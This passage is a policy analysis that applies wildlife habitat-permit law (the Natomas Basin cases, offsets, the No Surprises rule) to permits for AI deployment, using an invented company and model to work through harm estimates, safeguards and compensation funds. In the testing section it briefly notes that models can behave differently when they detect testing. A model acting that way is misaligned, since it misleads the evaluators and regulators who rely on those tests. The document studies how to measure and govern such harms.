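The harm also depends on which animals die. Losing young adults that are about to breed usually does more damage than losing old ones. Ecologists distinguish a source population, which produces surplus young that move elsewhere, from a sink population, which would die out without these newcomers. Suppose a valley holds a source population of 100 animals and supplies newcomers to a sink population of 60 on a nearby hillside. If a developer clears only the hillside, the species loses 60 animals. If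 the developer clears only the valley, the species loses 100 animals at once and the other 60 over the following years, because newcomers no longer reach the hillside.

For AI too, a declaration should show how the harm is distributed as well as how much there is. Fernhill declared that 6,000 fraud victims would lose an average of $5,000 each, or $30 million in total. But that average could mean that all 6,000 people lose $5,000, or that 5,400 lose $500 and 600 lose $45,500. In the second case, 600 people might lose their retirement savings.

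An even earlier problem with AI is that developers often count the people at risk rather than the people harmed. Suicidal chatbot users are the best-documented example.

### A million people a week

In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that was about 1.2 million people a week. By September 2026 it had more than a billion, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), and the same rate would now give more than 1.5 million. But OpenAI does not appear to have published a newer rate, and the old one may no longer hold.

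A permit would need a yearly figure, which is hard to derive from the weekly one. The yearly total could range from 1.2 million, if the same people appeared every week, to about 62 million, if they were different people every week. Adding the other groups that OpenAI reported, such as the 0.07% of weekly users with possible signs of psychosis or mania, would count some people more than once.

The rate is uncertain because the signs are rare. The medical information service epocrates reported on a classifier that looked for mental health topics in public chatbot conversations. It caught 87% of the relevant conversations and wrongly flagged only 5% of the others, but a third of its flags were wrong. That share is much higher for rarer conditions. Suppose a developer ran an equally accurate classifier on a million users, of whom 1,500 (0.15%) were planning suicide. It would correctly flag about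 1,300 of them and wrongly flag about 50,000 others, so 97% of its flags would be wrong. OpenAI must use something far more selective, since it reports a rate well below 5%. But it acknowledges that it must accept some false alarms to catch enough real cases, and that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

Even a perfect count would not show how much harm ChatGPT does, because it would include both people the model made worse and people it helped. Suppose that each week the model makes 1 in 1,000 of the 1.2 million people counted worse and helps 1 in 100. It then harms 1,200 people and helps 12,000. If the proportions were reversed, it would harm 12,000 and help 1,200, but the count would still be 1.2 million. Comparing users with non-users would not isolate the model's effect either, because people with suicidal thoughts are more likely to turn to a chatbot for support.

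OpenAI also reported that an update had reduced the rate of responses that fell short of its standards in these conversations by about 65%. That is probably good news, but we can't tell how good without the starting rate. If ChatGPT had been giving such responses to 10% of the 1.2 million people, 42,000 people a week would still get them after the update, compared with 4,200 if the starting rate had been 1%. A response can also fall short of the standards without doing any damage.

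Tech Policy Press' *We Need to Know More About How AI Is Affecting Mental Health* blames much of the general ignorance on deliberate secrecy by the big technology companies. Secrecy is surely part of the problem, since OpenAI could publish the missing rates. But disclosure would not be enough, because OpenAI doesn't know what most users do after they close the app.

A better method would be to give two versions of a model to randomly chosen groups and compare the outcomes. Suppose that 600,000 at-risk users got each version, and that about 1% of each group, or 6,000 people, went to hospital for self-harm in the following month. By chance alone, the two totals would differ by more than about 210 only one time in twenty, so an experiment of this size could detect a difference of about 4% between the versions. The company would need access to hospital records, which raises privacy problems,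 and it could not ethically give anyone a version it already believed was worse. The experiment also would not show whether either version was better than no chatbot. Still, a permit could require a developer to attempt an experiment like this for its most serious declared harms, and a company with hundreds of millions of users could get much better evidence this way than the planners at San Bruno could get about butterflies.

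### What tests can estimate

A developer applying for its first permit would have no real users to study, so it would have to rely on tests. In August 2026 Transluce, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an unusually large test. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations between people in a mental health crisis and 77 variants of models from eight developers, and used other AI models to grade the responses. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of these conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for three older models. The newest models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide.

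Such tests are useful for comparing models, because every model can face the same simulated users, but they are less useful for predicting how many people a model will harm. Transluce used 157 simulated users and made many of them deliberately difficult, so a model that fails in 10% of the conversations may fail far less often with real people. OpenAI gives the same warning about its own tests. Biologists seldom disagree about whether a bat is dead, but whether a response counts as a failure is partly a matter of judgement. When OpenAI asked clinicians to rate responses as desirable or undesirable, they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

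The number of conversations also limits what a test can rule out. If a model fails in a proportion p of conversations, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. For small p, this chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Testers who see no failures can therefore be 95% confident that p is below about 3/n. At that confidence level, 300 conversations with no failures rule out a failure rate above about 1%, while ruling out a rate above one in a million takes about three million conversations with no failures.

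If Transluce's conversations were spread evenly, each variant had about 650. Even a variant with no failures could still have a failure rate of up to about 0.5%. That bound is optimistic because the 650 conversations shared 157 simulated users, so they are not fully independent.

Fernhill would need much more precision than this. It declared that Wren's medical advice would put 400 people in hospital a year. If each of Wren's 50 million users has ten conversations a year about their health, that is one hospital case in every 1.25 million conversations. To show by testing that the rate is no higher, Fernhill would have to run 3.75 million realistic conversations without a single failure. A doctor who spent five minutes on each one would need about 150 years to read them all. Even if Fernhill's estimate were exactly right, Wren would probably fail, because the test would produce three failures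 on average. To have an 80% chance of passing, Wren would have to be about 13 times safer than Fernhill declared.

Testers can get by with far fewer conversations if they concentrate on the dangerous ones. If all the hospital cases came from the 1% of health conversations in which the user has urgent symptoms, the failure rate among these would be 1 in 12,500. Testing 37,500 conversations would then be enough, and one doctor could read them in about a year and a half. But this works only if the other 99% are safe. If they led to even one hospital case in every two million conversations, they would add about 250 cases a year, and the concentrated test would miss all of them. Models can also behave differently when they detect that someone is testing them, and testing more conversations will not fix that.

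For misuse, tests can provide only part of the estimate. If criminals ask Wren for 30 million scam messages a year, Wren writes 2% of them, and one in a hundred of those it writes leads to a victim, the result is Fernhill's 6,000 victims. Fernhill can measure the 2% before release, at least for the kinds of request its testers think of. The other two numbers depend on what criminals do, and if they make twice as many requests as expected, the number of victims doubles even if the model stays the same. Fernhill would also have to subtract the victims the same criminals would have cheated anyway with a different model.

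### System cards as declarations

Most large developers publish a system card with each new frontier model, describing its abilities, the tests they ran and the safeguards they added. This is the nearest thing AI has to the declaration in a habitat conservation plan. Its numbers are mostly test scores, such as how often the model refuses a dangerous request or makes something up. Some companies also publish risk reports about severe dangers, but these tend to argue that a risk is low without calculating how many people it might harm. The UK AI Security Institute's attack rates, described in the previous section, measure the share of simulated hacking tasks in which a model attacked an outsider, but predicting the number of real attacks would also require knowing how many such tasks customers will set.

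OpenAI's estimates of October 2025 go further than a test score because they include a rate from real use. They would still leave most of a permit application blank:

| What the application would need | What OpenAI published about suicide and self-harm |
|---|---|
| People at risk | 0.15% of weekly users |
| Poor responses in real use | A fall of about 65%, without the rate before or after |
| Poor responses in tests | 9% of more than 1,000 conversations chosen to be difficult |
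| People the model made worse | No estimate |
| People the model helped | No estimate |
| Margin of error | A warning that the estimates may change, but no range |

This would fail both tests used by Kareiva's team, which looked for a number for the take and an adequate assessment of its impact. But OpenAI was not applying for a permit, and about three-quarters of the cases in the wildlife study failed too, even though those applicants were.

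### Approving a release with a poor estimate

Kareiva's team recommended that the agencies approve less when applicants have poor data, rather than wait for perfect data, which would have stopped the programme altogether. The team said a plan with very poor data should cover a small area or a short period. If nobody can estimate the impact, the applicant should work out the worst case. The agencies should refuse a permit when crucial information is missing, particularly if the damage would be large or irreversible. In the 43 plans, however, applicants with poor data were no more likely than others to avoid or minimize the harm.

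An AI agency could apply this advice by approving a small release first. If Fernhill initially offered Wren to 1% of its intended users, or 500,000 people, its estimate would imply four hospital cases in a year. That is too few to confirm the estimate. But if the true rate were ten times higher, there would be about 40 cases, and the agency would have a good chance of noticing as long as somebody connected them with Wren. A developer that publishes its model's weights cannot limit the first release this way, so the agency should ask it for better evidence beforehand.

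The agency could also give developers a financial reason to research the harm. Under the charge suggested earlier, Fernhill would pay $5,000 for each fraud victim it declared, and would do best to declare a number that it had a 10% chance of exceeding. If it knew very little about how criminals would use Wren, that number might be 18,000, which would cost $90 million a year. If better research brought the number down to 8,000, Fernhill would pay $40 million, so the research would be worth several million dollars. Many of the wildlife applicants, by contrast, got their permits without giving a number.

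## Mitigation and whether it works

The city of Sacramento was one of the applicants that got a permit without saying how many animals would die. Its plan covered building in the Natomas Basin, a floodplain on the city's northern edge. Conservation groups sued, arguing among other things that the law required a number. In *National Wildlife Federation v. Babbitt*, Judge Levi (2000) disagreed and accepted a general description of the effects on each species, but still ruled against the permit, largely because of weaknesses in the mitigation and its funding.

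### Avoid, reduce, offset

Planners usually expect a developer to mitigate harm in a set order, first avoiding it, then reducing what it cannot avoid, and finally offsetting whatever remains. In *Subverting Congress' Intent*, Eubanks (2015) reads the Endangered Species Act as following this order, with the aim of minimizing harm and then mitigating what is unavoidable "despite all reasonable minimization efforts".

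Offsets come last because they are the least certain to work. If a developer drains a pond and digs another to compensate, frogs may never settle in the new one. Even a successful offset can take years to replace what was lost.

The permit requires applicants to minimize and mitigate harm "to the maximum extent practicable", a phrase that neither the Act nor any formal regulation defines. It could mean that an applicant must do as much as it can afford, or that it must make up for the harm it causes and may do less only if making up for all of it is impracticable. A rich developer that does little damage would have to do a great deal under the first reading and very little under the second. The Natomas cases began close to the first reading and ended closer to the second.

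### The Natomas Basin

The basin covers about 53,000 acres, mostly farmland. The giant garter snake, a threatened species, lives in its rice fields and canals, and Swainson's hawks hunt over its open ground. The planners expected developers to build on 17,500 acres over 50 years. Developers would pay $2,240 for each acre they built on, and a conservancy would use the money to buy and manage half an acre of reserve for each of those acres, or about 8,750 acres in all. The Fish and Wildlife Service approved the city's permit in December 1997.

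Levi found no evidence that $2,240 was the most that developers could practicably pay. The Service had relied on "common and local wisdom" that a fee of $2,000 to $2,500 was practicable, without an economic analysis or a comparison with fees in similar plans. Levi held that the Service had to show that a higher fee would be impracticable, not just that the proposed one was practicable.

A few years later another developer in the basin faced a fee of $10,027 an acre, also for half an acre of habitat per acre developed. This suggests that local wisdom about the most builders could pay, which came from a working group of landowners, was a poor guide. It does not prove that builders could have paid that much in 1997, since costs and property values may have risen.

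The funding had a worse problem, because the conservancy could raise the fee to cover higher costs only on land not yet developed, and for most kinds of cost only by up to 50%. The city had about 7,500 acres left to build on, which would raise $16.8 million at $2,240 an acre, and it expected to use them quickly. If reserves cost twice as much as planned, the conservancy would be another $16.8 million short and would have to recover the money from later builders outside the city. The neighbouring counties had not joined the plan, so there might be no later builders to charge.

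The Service had asked the city to guarantee the funding. The city refused because that would make it broadly liable, and the Service dropped the request. In court, the city argued that the threat of losing its permit was a sufficient guarantee. Levi rejected this argument because the Act requires the applicant to "ensure" adequate funding, and the Service's power to revoke a permit does not provide funding.

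Kostyack (2001), in *NWF v. Babbitt*, adds a practical reason. Kostyack was the conservation groups' lead lawyer, so he was not neutral, but his argument is good. Once the houses are finished and the snakes are gone, the permit holder no longer needs the permit, and would rather hand it back than pay if the habitat reserves run short of money.

In a 2001 settlement, the city accepted much higher fees and guaranteed to cover any shortfall, which it had earlier refused to do. The revised 2003 plan allowed building on 15,517 acres, according to the Natomas Basin Conservancy, and still required half an acre of habitat for each acre developed. It also removed the cap on fees and required the conservancy to keep 200 acres of reserve land on hand so that building would not outpace land purchases.

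The same judge upheld the new permits in 2005, in a decision summarized in the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Habitat Conservation Plans Under the Endangered Species Act*. This time Levi considered whether the mitigation was in proportion to the take and whether it was the most the applicant could practicably do. Strong evidence on one could make up for weaker evidence on the other. "Practicable" meant "reasonably capable of being accomplished", which is less demanding than "possible". The city and Sutter County had hired an expert to analyse whether developers could pay more, and the Service's own analysis went further. A state appeal court also upheld the plan, as the California Planning & Development Report recounts.

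The lawsuit therefore produced better evidence and more reliable funding, but it did not raise the ratio. This is roughly what one should expect, because courts can make an agency explain its decision but rarely choose the mitigation themselves.

### When the offset is enough

The standard had begun to change a year earlier, with a 1,892-acre business park next to Sacramento's airport. The site was fallow farmland of little use to snakes or hawks. Its developers would replace about 2,000 acres of poor habitat with about 1,000 acres managed for wildlife. The conservation groups argued that the developers should buy as much habitat as they could afford.

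In *National Wildlife Federation v. Norton* (2004), Judge Levi rejected the argument that applicants must provide as much mitigation as they can afford. He reasoned that if a project destroys an acre that supports one animal, the applicant should not have to create 100 acres for 100 animals just because it is rich. Once the Service had found that the mitigation more than made up for the take, it did not have to ask whether the developers could pay for more.

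A federal appeals court took a similar view in 2016 in *Union Neighbors United v. Jewell*, a case about a wind farm in Ohio. The company proposed to keep its turbines still on nights from April to October unless the wind reached 6 metres per second, because bats fly less in strong wind. Under this plan, it expected the turbines to kill 5.2 endangered Indiana bats a year. The Service had also considered a weaker option that would kill 12 and a full night-time shutdown that would kill none. The plaintiffs wanted the Service to also consider a threshold of 6.5 metres per second.

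The court accepted the Service's view that an applicant who fully offsets the take need not do more, even if doing more is practicable. It also agreed that the "impacts" an applicant must mitigate are those on the population, not on each bat. However, a separate law on environmental review required the Service to consider, though not to require, an economically feasible option that would kill fewer bats than the company's proposal, and the Service had not done so.

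These rulings weaken the order of measures, because if a full offset is enough, a company can kill more bats and buy more habitat even when it could afford to slow its turbines a little more. That may be reasonable for bats if the offset works and the population ends up no smaller, but it relies heavily on the agency's judgement that the offset is full.

Courts check that judgement to some extent. In a 2002 case about a housing development and a rare squirrel, an appeals court held that the Service cannot take a developer's word that a less harmful layout is impracticable. The Service then did its own analysis and left the permit in force. In 2014 a judge found "limited scientific support" for the claim that Montana's plan would fully make up for harm to grizzly bears. In 2015 another judge faulted the Service for giving a timber company credit for owl habitat on neighbouring federal land,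 since only the applicant's own measures count.

### How good the measures were

Kareiva's team also looked at whether the mitigation in the 43 plans was likely to work. Most plans used avoidance and reduction more often than offsets. Applicants proposed to avoid harm for 74% of species and to reduce it on the site for 83%. The researchers point out that these measures are usually also the cheapest and easiest.

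The mitigation addressed the main threat for 85% of species, but did so sufficiently for only 57%. So applicants usually knew what the problem was, but for many species they proposed too little to solve it, or something that might not work.

The researchers also scored the evidence behind each type of measure from 0, for no data, to 3, for ample evidence that it would succeed. No type averaged above 2. Buying land, legally protecting it, and avoiding or reducing harm had the best support. Habitat banks, in which a developer pays into an account later used to buy land, had some of the weakest. Yet plans that used a habitat bank tended to rely on it for a major part of the mitigation. Banks are convenient for developers because the developer's obligation ends with the payment, while the biological risk passes to somebody else.

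Relocation also often lacked evidence that it worked. In one case, nearly 80% of the 480 Utah prairie dogs that were moved disappeared or died. Recording all 480 as "relocated" would make the mitigation look complete, although only about 100 were known to have survived. Relocation has still remained an accepted measure. In 2009 a federal court upheld a permit to trap prairie dogs that were damaging land in Cedar City, Utah, and move them to a protected site. The site already had suitable habitat, and the permit holders had to keep its vegetation suitable.

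Poor evidence that a measure works matters less if the applicant has to try it before causing the harm. If a relocation fails before builders clear the old colony, the developer can still stop and try something else. For 23% of species in the sample, though, the take came before the mitigation.

Of the plans, 98% named a source of money for mitigation, and 77% had significant funds set aside at the start. The Natomas plan also named a source, but the money might have run out before the reserves were complete. A regulator should therefore ask who will pay if the estimate is wrong.

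The strongest evidence of improvement is in the quality of the analysis. Kareiva's team found adequate analysis of mitigation for only 10% of species in plans approved before 1995, compared with 59% in plans from 1995 to 1997. This rise happened before the Natomas ruling. The agencies' growing experience may have helped, as may their first handbook for these plans, published in 1996. Better analysis makes success more likely, but it does not show that the animals did better.

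### Whether species recovered

In *Endangered species conservation on private land*, Langpap and Kerkvliet (2012) present what they describe as the first comprehensive analysis of how habitat conservation plans affect species' recovery. They found a significant positive effect, which was larger for species with relatively large plans. They did not find strong evidence that plans covering many species worked better than plans covering few.

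Weiland explains in *Resource economists find conservation plans contribute to species recovery* that the economists measured success by each species' recovery status in the Fish and Wildlife Service's reports to Congress. They combined this with data on the plans and the species' characteristics, and tested statistically whether species with a plan tended to have a better status.

Nobody assigned the plans at random, so the species that have them might have done better anyway. Suppose that 60% of birds and 30% of insects are stable or improving, with or without a plan. If birds make up 80% of the species with plans and 30% of those without, and insects make up the rest, then 54% of the species with plans will be stable or improving, compared with 39% of those without. The plans will seem to raise the rate by 15 percentage points even though they have no effect.

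Langpap and Kerkvliet used data on species' characteristics, which lets researchers compare birds with birds and so removes this error. Adjusting for things nobody has recorded, such as how much the local government cares about wildlife, is harder. A county that cares may be more likely to write a large plan and to help the species in many other ways, which could also explain why larger plans went with larger benefits.

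The comparison could also understate how much the plans helped. Builders apply for permits where they want to build, and a species in the path of a growing city is probably in more trouble than one in a remote canyon.

The results may also be biased, because the agency that approved the plans judged the species' status, and its biologists probably knew more about species with plans because people were studying them. Still, the study is evidence in the programme's favour, and it uses outcomes, which the reviews of documents could not. The plans probably helped on average compared with having no plan, though by an uncertain amount. This is different from a comparison with a strictly enforced ban. Where enforcement is weak, landowners without a permit often clear the land anyway.

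Later work has not settled the matter, and after four decades there is only one broad statistical study of outcomes. In *Improving species status assessments under the U.S. Endangered Species Act*, Noss, Cartwright and colleagues (2021) describe the record of multispecies plans as mixed, and cite several analyses suggesting that they are of lower quality than single-species plans. They attribute the frequent failures to causes including badly designed reserves, too little money and political interference. Harl, Madden and colleagues reviewed 629 plans covering 748 species and still described the programme's impact as "inadequately understood".

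### The longer record on wetlands

Wetlands offer more evidence about offsets. Under the Clean Water Act, a developer needs a federal permit to fill in a wetland, and must normally avoid what damage they can, reduce the rest, and compensate for what remains by restoring or creating wetland elsewhere. Inspectors can visit the replacement site and compare it with a natural wetland, which is easier than working out why a species is recovering.

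In 2001, a National Research Council committee concluded in *Compensating for Wetland Losses Under the Clean Water Act* that the programme was not meeting its goal of no net loss of wetland functions, such as filtering water and supporting wildlife. *Structural and Functional Loss in Restored Wetland Ecosystems* (Moreno-Mateos and colleagues, 2012) drew on data from 621 wetland sites around the world. Even a century after restoration, measures of plant and animal life averaged 26% lower than in comparable natural wetlands, and measures of chemical processes such as carbon storage averaged 23% lower.

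An agency can allow for the lower value of restored wetland by asking for more land. If a restored acre reaches three-quarters of the value of a natural one, replacing one natural acre takes about 1.33 restored acres. The extra land doesn't make up for the loss while the new wetland grows, and the calculation assumes the project doesn't fail outright.

Offsets that protect existing habitat have a different problem, because the habitat might have survived anyway. Suppose a developer destroys 100 acres and protects 50 others that had a 20% chance of development. On average the protection saves only 10 acres. The developer can add to that by improving the 50 acres, and the Natomas planners relied partly on such improvements. They also assumed that much of the basin would remain farmland without anyone paying to protect it.

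San Diego's plan combined several of these weaknesses. Seven of the 85 species it covered live in vernal pools, shallow pools that fill in the rainy season. In 2006 a judge blocked the part of the permit that covered those seven, partly because it relied on measures the Service had called "ineffective, experimental, and inadequate". The judge found the rest of the plan sound and beneficial for the other 78 species.

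The wildlife and wetland evidence supports the traditional order of avoiding damage first and offsetting it second. Offsets can help, but they are less reliable than avoidance, so an agency should not treat a promised offset as equal to harm prevented.

### Preventing harm from a model

An AI developer can avoid some harm by leaving out a dangerous feature or by not offering it to the people most likely to misuse it. It can reduce harm by screening requests, checking customers' identities and training the model to handle a crisis better. The developer can often have these safeguards working on the first day of deployment, so it should be easier to put mitigation in place before harm occurs than it is in wildlife plans.

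A staged release can reduce harm at the start and give the company time to learn how to reduce it later. Suppose Fernhill, an invented company, offers its model Wren to a tenth of its users for the first three months. At 6,000 fraud victims a year, a full release would produce 1,500 victims in that time and the limited release about 150, so staging avoids about 1,350 frauds in the first year. If Fernhill learns nothing, the yearly number returns to 6,000 after the full release. The delay is worth much more if the company uses it to measure the harm and improve the safeguards before expanding.

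Deciding how many safeguards are practicable raises the Natomas problem again. Fernhill's application compared its own plan only with a release to verified businesses. This is a bit like comparing a wind farm's plan with shutting down every night. The useful comparison is often with the next step up. An agency might ask for a table like this one, in which the costs are invented:

| Safeguard, added to those above it | Extra yearly cost | Fraud victims left | Cost per victim prevented |
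|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 15,000 | – |
| Screening and identity checks (Fernhill's plan) | $12 million | 6,000 | $1,333 |
| Message limits for new accounts | $8 million | 4,500 | $5,333 |
| Human review of suspicious accounts | $25 million | 3,500 | $25,000 |
| Release to businesses only | $500 million | 1,000 | $200,000 |

If the agency counted only the average loss of $5,000, it would require nothing beyond Fernhill's plan. If it also counted the victims' distress and the time they spend dealing with banks and police, it would probably require message limits. If "practicable" meant what the company could afford, the agency might also require human review, since $25 million is only 50 cents per user. If a full offset were enough, as in the wind farm case, Fernhill could skip every safeguard and pay 15,000 victims $5,000 each.

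An AI statute should rule out that last result, which legislators could do by requiring companies to take all practicable preventive measures before the agency considers any offset. The statute should also say how much the agency may ask a company to spend to prevent each kind of harm, because a word like "practicable" leaves too much to negotiation.

Even a good safeguard may not keep working, because criminals learn to disguise their requests. A wind farm's precautions don't have this problem, since bats don't learn to evade them by flying in stronger winds. Fernhill's plan prevents 60% of the fraud. If criminals adapt and that figure falls to 40%, the number of victims rises from 6,000 to 9,000, which is 50% more than the permit allows.

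Some criminals will also switch to another company's model. If half of the 9,000 frauds that Wren's safeguards prevent happen anyway with a competitor's help, the safeguards protect only 4,500 people. The safeguards are still worth having, but this switching is a reason to apply similar rules to all developers. Fernhill also should not get credit for mitigation by others. By the reasoning of the owl case, it could count a bank's fraud filter only if it paid for the filter.

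### What an offset could mean for people

The conservation groups in the airport case argued that the plan failed to protect the individual snakes on the site. Levi answered that the permit exists to allow harm to individual animals, as long as the species survives. That reasoning can't justify a permit for AI deployment, because the individuals harmed would be people.

Fernhill could imitate a wildlife offset by paying banks to warn customers about suspicious transfers. If the warnings saved 6,000 people from fraud, they would offset the 6,000 cheated with Wren's help, and the country would have as many victims as it would without Wren. This would be a real benefit, but the people cheated with Wren's help would still have lost their money, and protecting others would not compensate them.

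An offset of this kind makes more sense where the harm falls on a shared system. If AI agents burden open-source projects with bad code, AI developers could pay for more reviewers. The projects might then be as secure as before, and the payment would go to roughly the group that was harmed. As with habitat, the agency would have to check that the money paid for reviewers the projects would not otherwise have had.

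Compensation is the closest thing to an offset for harm to individuals. Economists sometimes call a change an improvement if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, even if they never pay them. A permit that requires payment is stricter than this test because the losers actually get the money. The difference matters for fraud victims who get no benefit from Wren.

A company can compensate people for harm without ever having had their consent. The legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed drew this distinction in a 1972 article, *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*. Under a property rule, anyone who wants something of yours needs your agreement, so you set the price. Under a liability rule, they can take it without your agreement if they pay a price set by an official. A permit with compensation is a liability rule. That is tolerable for a $500 loss that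 the company repays promptly, with something extra for the trouble. It is much less tolerable for a serious injury, which many people would not have accepted at any price, and no payment can compensate someone who has died. Permits should therefore depend more on prevention as the harm becomes more severe.

### Funds, bonds and insurance

Fernhill proposed a compensation fund, which it would fill before the release. A fund is faster than a lawsuit and pays even if the company later goes bankrupt. The United States already has one for vaccine injuries, financed by a tax on each dose. The programme presumes that the vaccine caused certain injuries if they appear within a set time after vaccination, unless there is evidence of another cause. An AI fund could use a similar rule, for instance by presuming that Wren was involved if the text of a scam matched Fernhill's records.

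The main objection is that most victims would never claim because, as with lawsuits, many would not know that Wren was involved. Suppose one in five claims successfully. The fund then pays out $6 million of the $30 million set aside each year. If Fernhill gets the rest back, its safeguards save it only $9 million a year in compensation, because it would have paid for only 1,800 of the 9,000 frauds they prevent. The safeguards cost $12 million in the table above, so Fernhill would lose money by installing them.

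The non-refundable charge for each declared victim, suggested earlier, would correct this. The fund could spend the leftover money on finding victims and preventing fraud.

Another objection is that a fund lets companies treat harm as something they can pay for rather than as a wrong. *A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reports an experiment in which day-care centres in Israel began to fine parents who collected their children late. More parents came late, apparently because they felt that they were paying for the extra time. Companies may respond differently because they already count costs, but a price could still weaken the consciences of their engineers and managers. The much larger penalty for harm above the allowance would limit this effect.

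A bond would help if the fund proved too small. Kostyack suggests that a permit holder should buy a performance bond or private insurance to cover any shortfall in a habitat plan. A surety, the financial firm behind a bond, promises to pay if the holder does not, and can then try to recover the money from the holder. If a surety charged 2% a year, a $30 million bond would cost Fernhill $600,000 a year and would cover a doubling of its fraud victims. Kostyack argues that holders who must pay for failure would also stop taking scientific shortcuts when designing their plans. A developer with a bond would likewise have less reason to declare 6,000 victims if it privately expected 12,000.

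Bonds suit jobs with a fairly predictable cost, such as restoring 100 acres of marsh. A surety that could not estimate the harm from a new model might refuse to issue a bond, or demand so much collateral that only the largest companies could afford it. The agency could first approve a small release with a small bond, then require a larger bond as the number of users grew.

Insurance spreads the risk among many companies, and an insurer that expects to pay claims has reason to inspect its customers' safeguards and charge careless ones more. But insurers work best with long records of many separate losses, like car accidents. Frontier models have short records, and their losses may be linked. If ten developers rely on the same screening method and criminals find a way around it, all ten may claim in the same month. Insurers would also have little reason to worry about victims who never claim,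 since they pay only for claims.

Developers could instead insure one another. The airport business park worked somewhat like this. All its landowners had to join an association, which could charge extra fees on already developed land if the mitigation money ran short and place a claim on the property of anyone who refused to pay. Similarly, American nuclear power companies each buy insurance up to a limit, and if an accident costs more than that, all of them contribute up to a fixed amount per reactor. A pool of AI developers would have more money than any one of them, and its members would have a reason to watch each other's safety practices. Careful companies would object, with some reason, to paying for careless ones, so contributions should depend on each company's record.

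A pool can also collect payment after the harm has happened. By the time anyone has counted the victims of an old model, the AI developer may have replaced it and be glad to give up the permit to deploy it. To prevent this problem, the business park's developers had to buy all the mitigation land before they could start on the last 10% of the site. An AI agency could refuse to let a company expand a release, or launch its next model, until it had paid what it owed for the last one.

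## Guarantees to the permit holder and later correction

A permit holder can do everything its plan requires and still leave a species in danger. A drought may kill the replanted habitat, a new disease may arrive, or the plan may have required too little from the start. Somebody then has to pay for more protection, or the species goes without it. Since 1994, the US government has promised permit holders who follow their plans that they will not have to pay for the extra protection.

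### The No Surprises guarantee

The Interior Department announced the No Surprises policy in August 1994, because developers were reluctant to commit land and money to a plan that the wildlife agencies could reopen later. Environmental groups sued in 1996, partly because the agencies had not invited public comment. The agencies took comments and issued the policy as a formal rule in February 1998. After further litigation, a federal judge upheld the rule in 2007.

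Many people credit the guarantee with the programme's rapid growth in the 1990s, according to Camacho and colleagues. It probably helped a good deal, but enforcement was also stricter in those years, so the guarantee's share of the growth is hard to measure.

The guarantee lasts as long as the permit, and permits in the 208 plans that Kareiva's team surveyed ran from seven months to 100 years. If the chance of a serious change that the plan does not cover were 3% each year, the chance of at least one such change would be under 2% in seven months, about 60% in 30 years and about 95% in a century. Climate change makes such changes more likely, but only 11 of the 32 plans in a review cited by Camacho and colleagues mentioned it.

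### Who pays when conditions change

The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Enhancement of Survival and Incidental Take Permits* (2024), a revision of the permit rules, keeps the guarantee and distinguishes changed circumstances from unforeseen ones. Changed circumstances are those the applicant and the agency can reasonably anticipate and plan for, such as a fire in a fire-prone area. Unforeseen circumstances are those they could not reasonably have anticipated and that substantially harm the species.

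| What happens | Example | Who pays for extra measures |
|---|---|---|
| A foreseeable change that the plan covers | A reserve burns, and the plan promises replanting | The permit holder, as far as the plan says |
| A foreseeable change that the plan leaves out | A reserve burns, and the plan does not mention fire | The permit holder only if it agrees |
| An unforeseen change | An unknown disease kills half the animals | The government, if it has the money |

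The protection in the second row is surprisingly generous, because a permit holder that leaves an obvious risk out of its plan gets much the same protection as one that encounters a risk nobody could have predicted. The agency's main chance to prevent this is before approval, when it can reject a plan with obvious gaps.

In the third case, the agency has to prove that the circumstances were unforeseen. It can then ask the holder to rearrange its existing measures, for instance by managing a reserve differently, but not to provide more land, water or money. Anyone else may help the species at their own expense. According to the people Camacho and colleagues interviewed, the federal government has very rarely done so, and in practice the species often goes without the extra help.

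The agency may still revoke the permit if continuing the project would breach the survival limit and nobody has fixed the problem. This power is narrower than its power over most other wildlife permits, which it can also revoke when the affected population declines so far that the activity would hinder its recovery. Under the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service rule, a holder that gives up its permit still owes the mitigation for any take that has already happened.

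Congress may strengthen the guarantee. The House Committee on Natural Resources' *ESA Amendments Act of 2025* (2026) describes a bill that would forbid the government to seek additional mitigation, through any federal, state or local process, from a permit holder that is following its plan. A bipartisan Senate bill introduced in September 2026 would instead offer regulatory relief to landowners who meet "conservation milestones". Neither bill had become law by early October, when Jones's *Endangered Species Act Bill Tests Recovery Push* (2026) described the debate as unsettled.

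### Why permit holders have little reason to look for problems

The agencies also want plans to use adaptive management, changing the measures as results come in. The guarantee makes this expensive for the permit holder. The biologist George Wilhere pointed out the problem in 2002, and the legal scholar Alejandro Camacho, in *Making Regulation Evolve*, developed it into a broader criticism of the programme. The argument runs roughly as follows:

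1. The applicant writes the plan, including the list of changes it will respond to.
2. Every change on the list may cost it money later, and a change it leaves off will not. It therefore keeps the list short.
3. After approval, the holder has to act on a listed change only if data show that further measures are necessary. Research could produce those data, so the holder does little research.
4. If a problem turns out to be unforeseen, the agency has to prove it and find the money. Its staff therefore have little reason to look for problems either.

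Suppose a timber company could spend $1 million studying the owls on its land, with a 20% chance of finding a problem that would cost $10 million to fix. If the plan lists that problem, the company would have to fix it, so skipping the study saves $3 million on average, which is the $1 million for research plus $2 million in expected repairs. If the plan doesn't list it, the company has no duty to fix it, and skipping the study still saves $1 million.

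A penalty could change this. Suppose outsiders would find half the problems the company missed, and the company would then have to pay for the repairs plus a penalty. Not looking would cost it 0.2 × 0.5 × ($10 million + the penalty) on average, which is more than $3 million if the penalty is above $20 million. If the company had to pay only half the repair cost for problems it found itself, a penalty above $10 million would be enough.

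The plans are largely consistent with this argument. Camacho notes that only 15 of the 43 plans Kareiva's team read closely had any mechanism for adapting to new information. Plans based on poor data needed such a mechanism most but were less likely to have one. Among 38 cases with insufficient data, 45% discussed adaptive management, compared with 77% of 48 cases with adequate data. A Seattle newspaper later found that 25 of 88 large plans approved between 1995 and 2004 had provisions for changing the plan if the mitigation failed.

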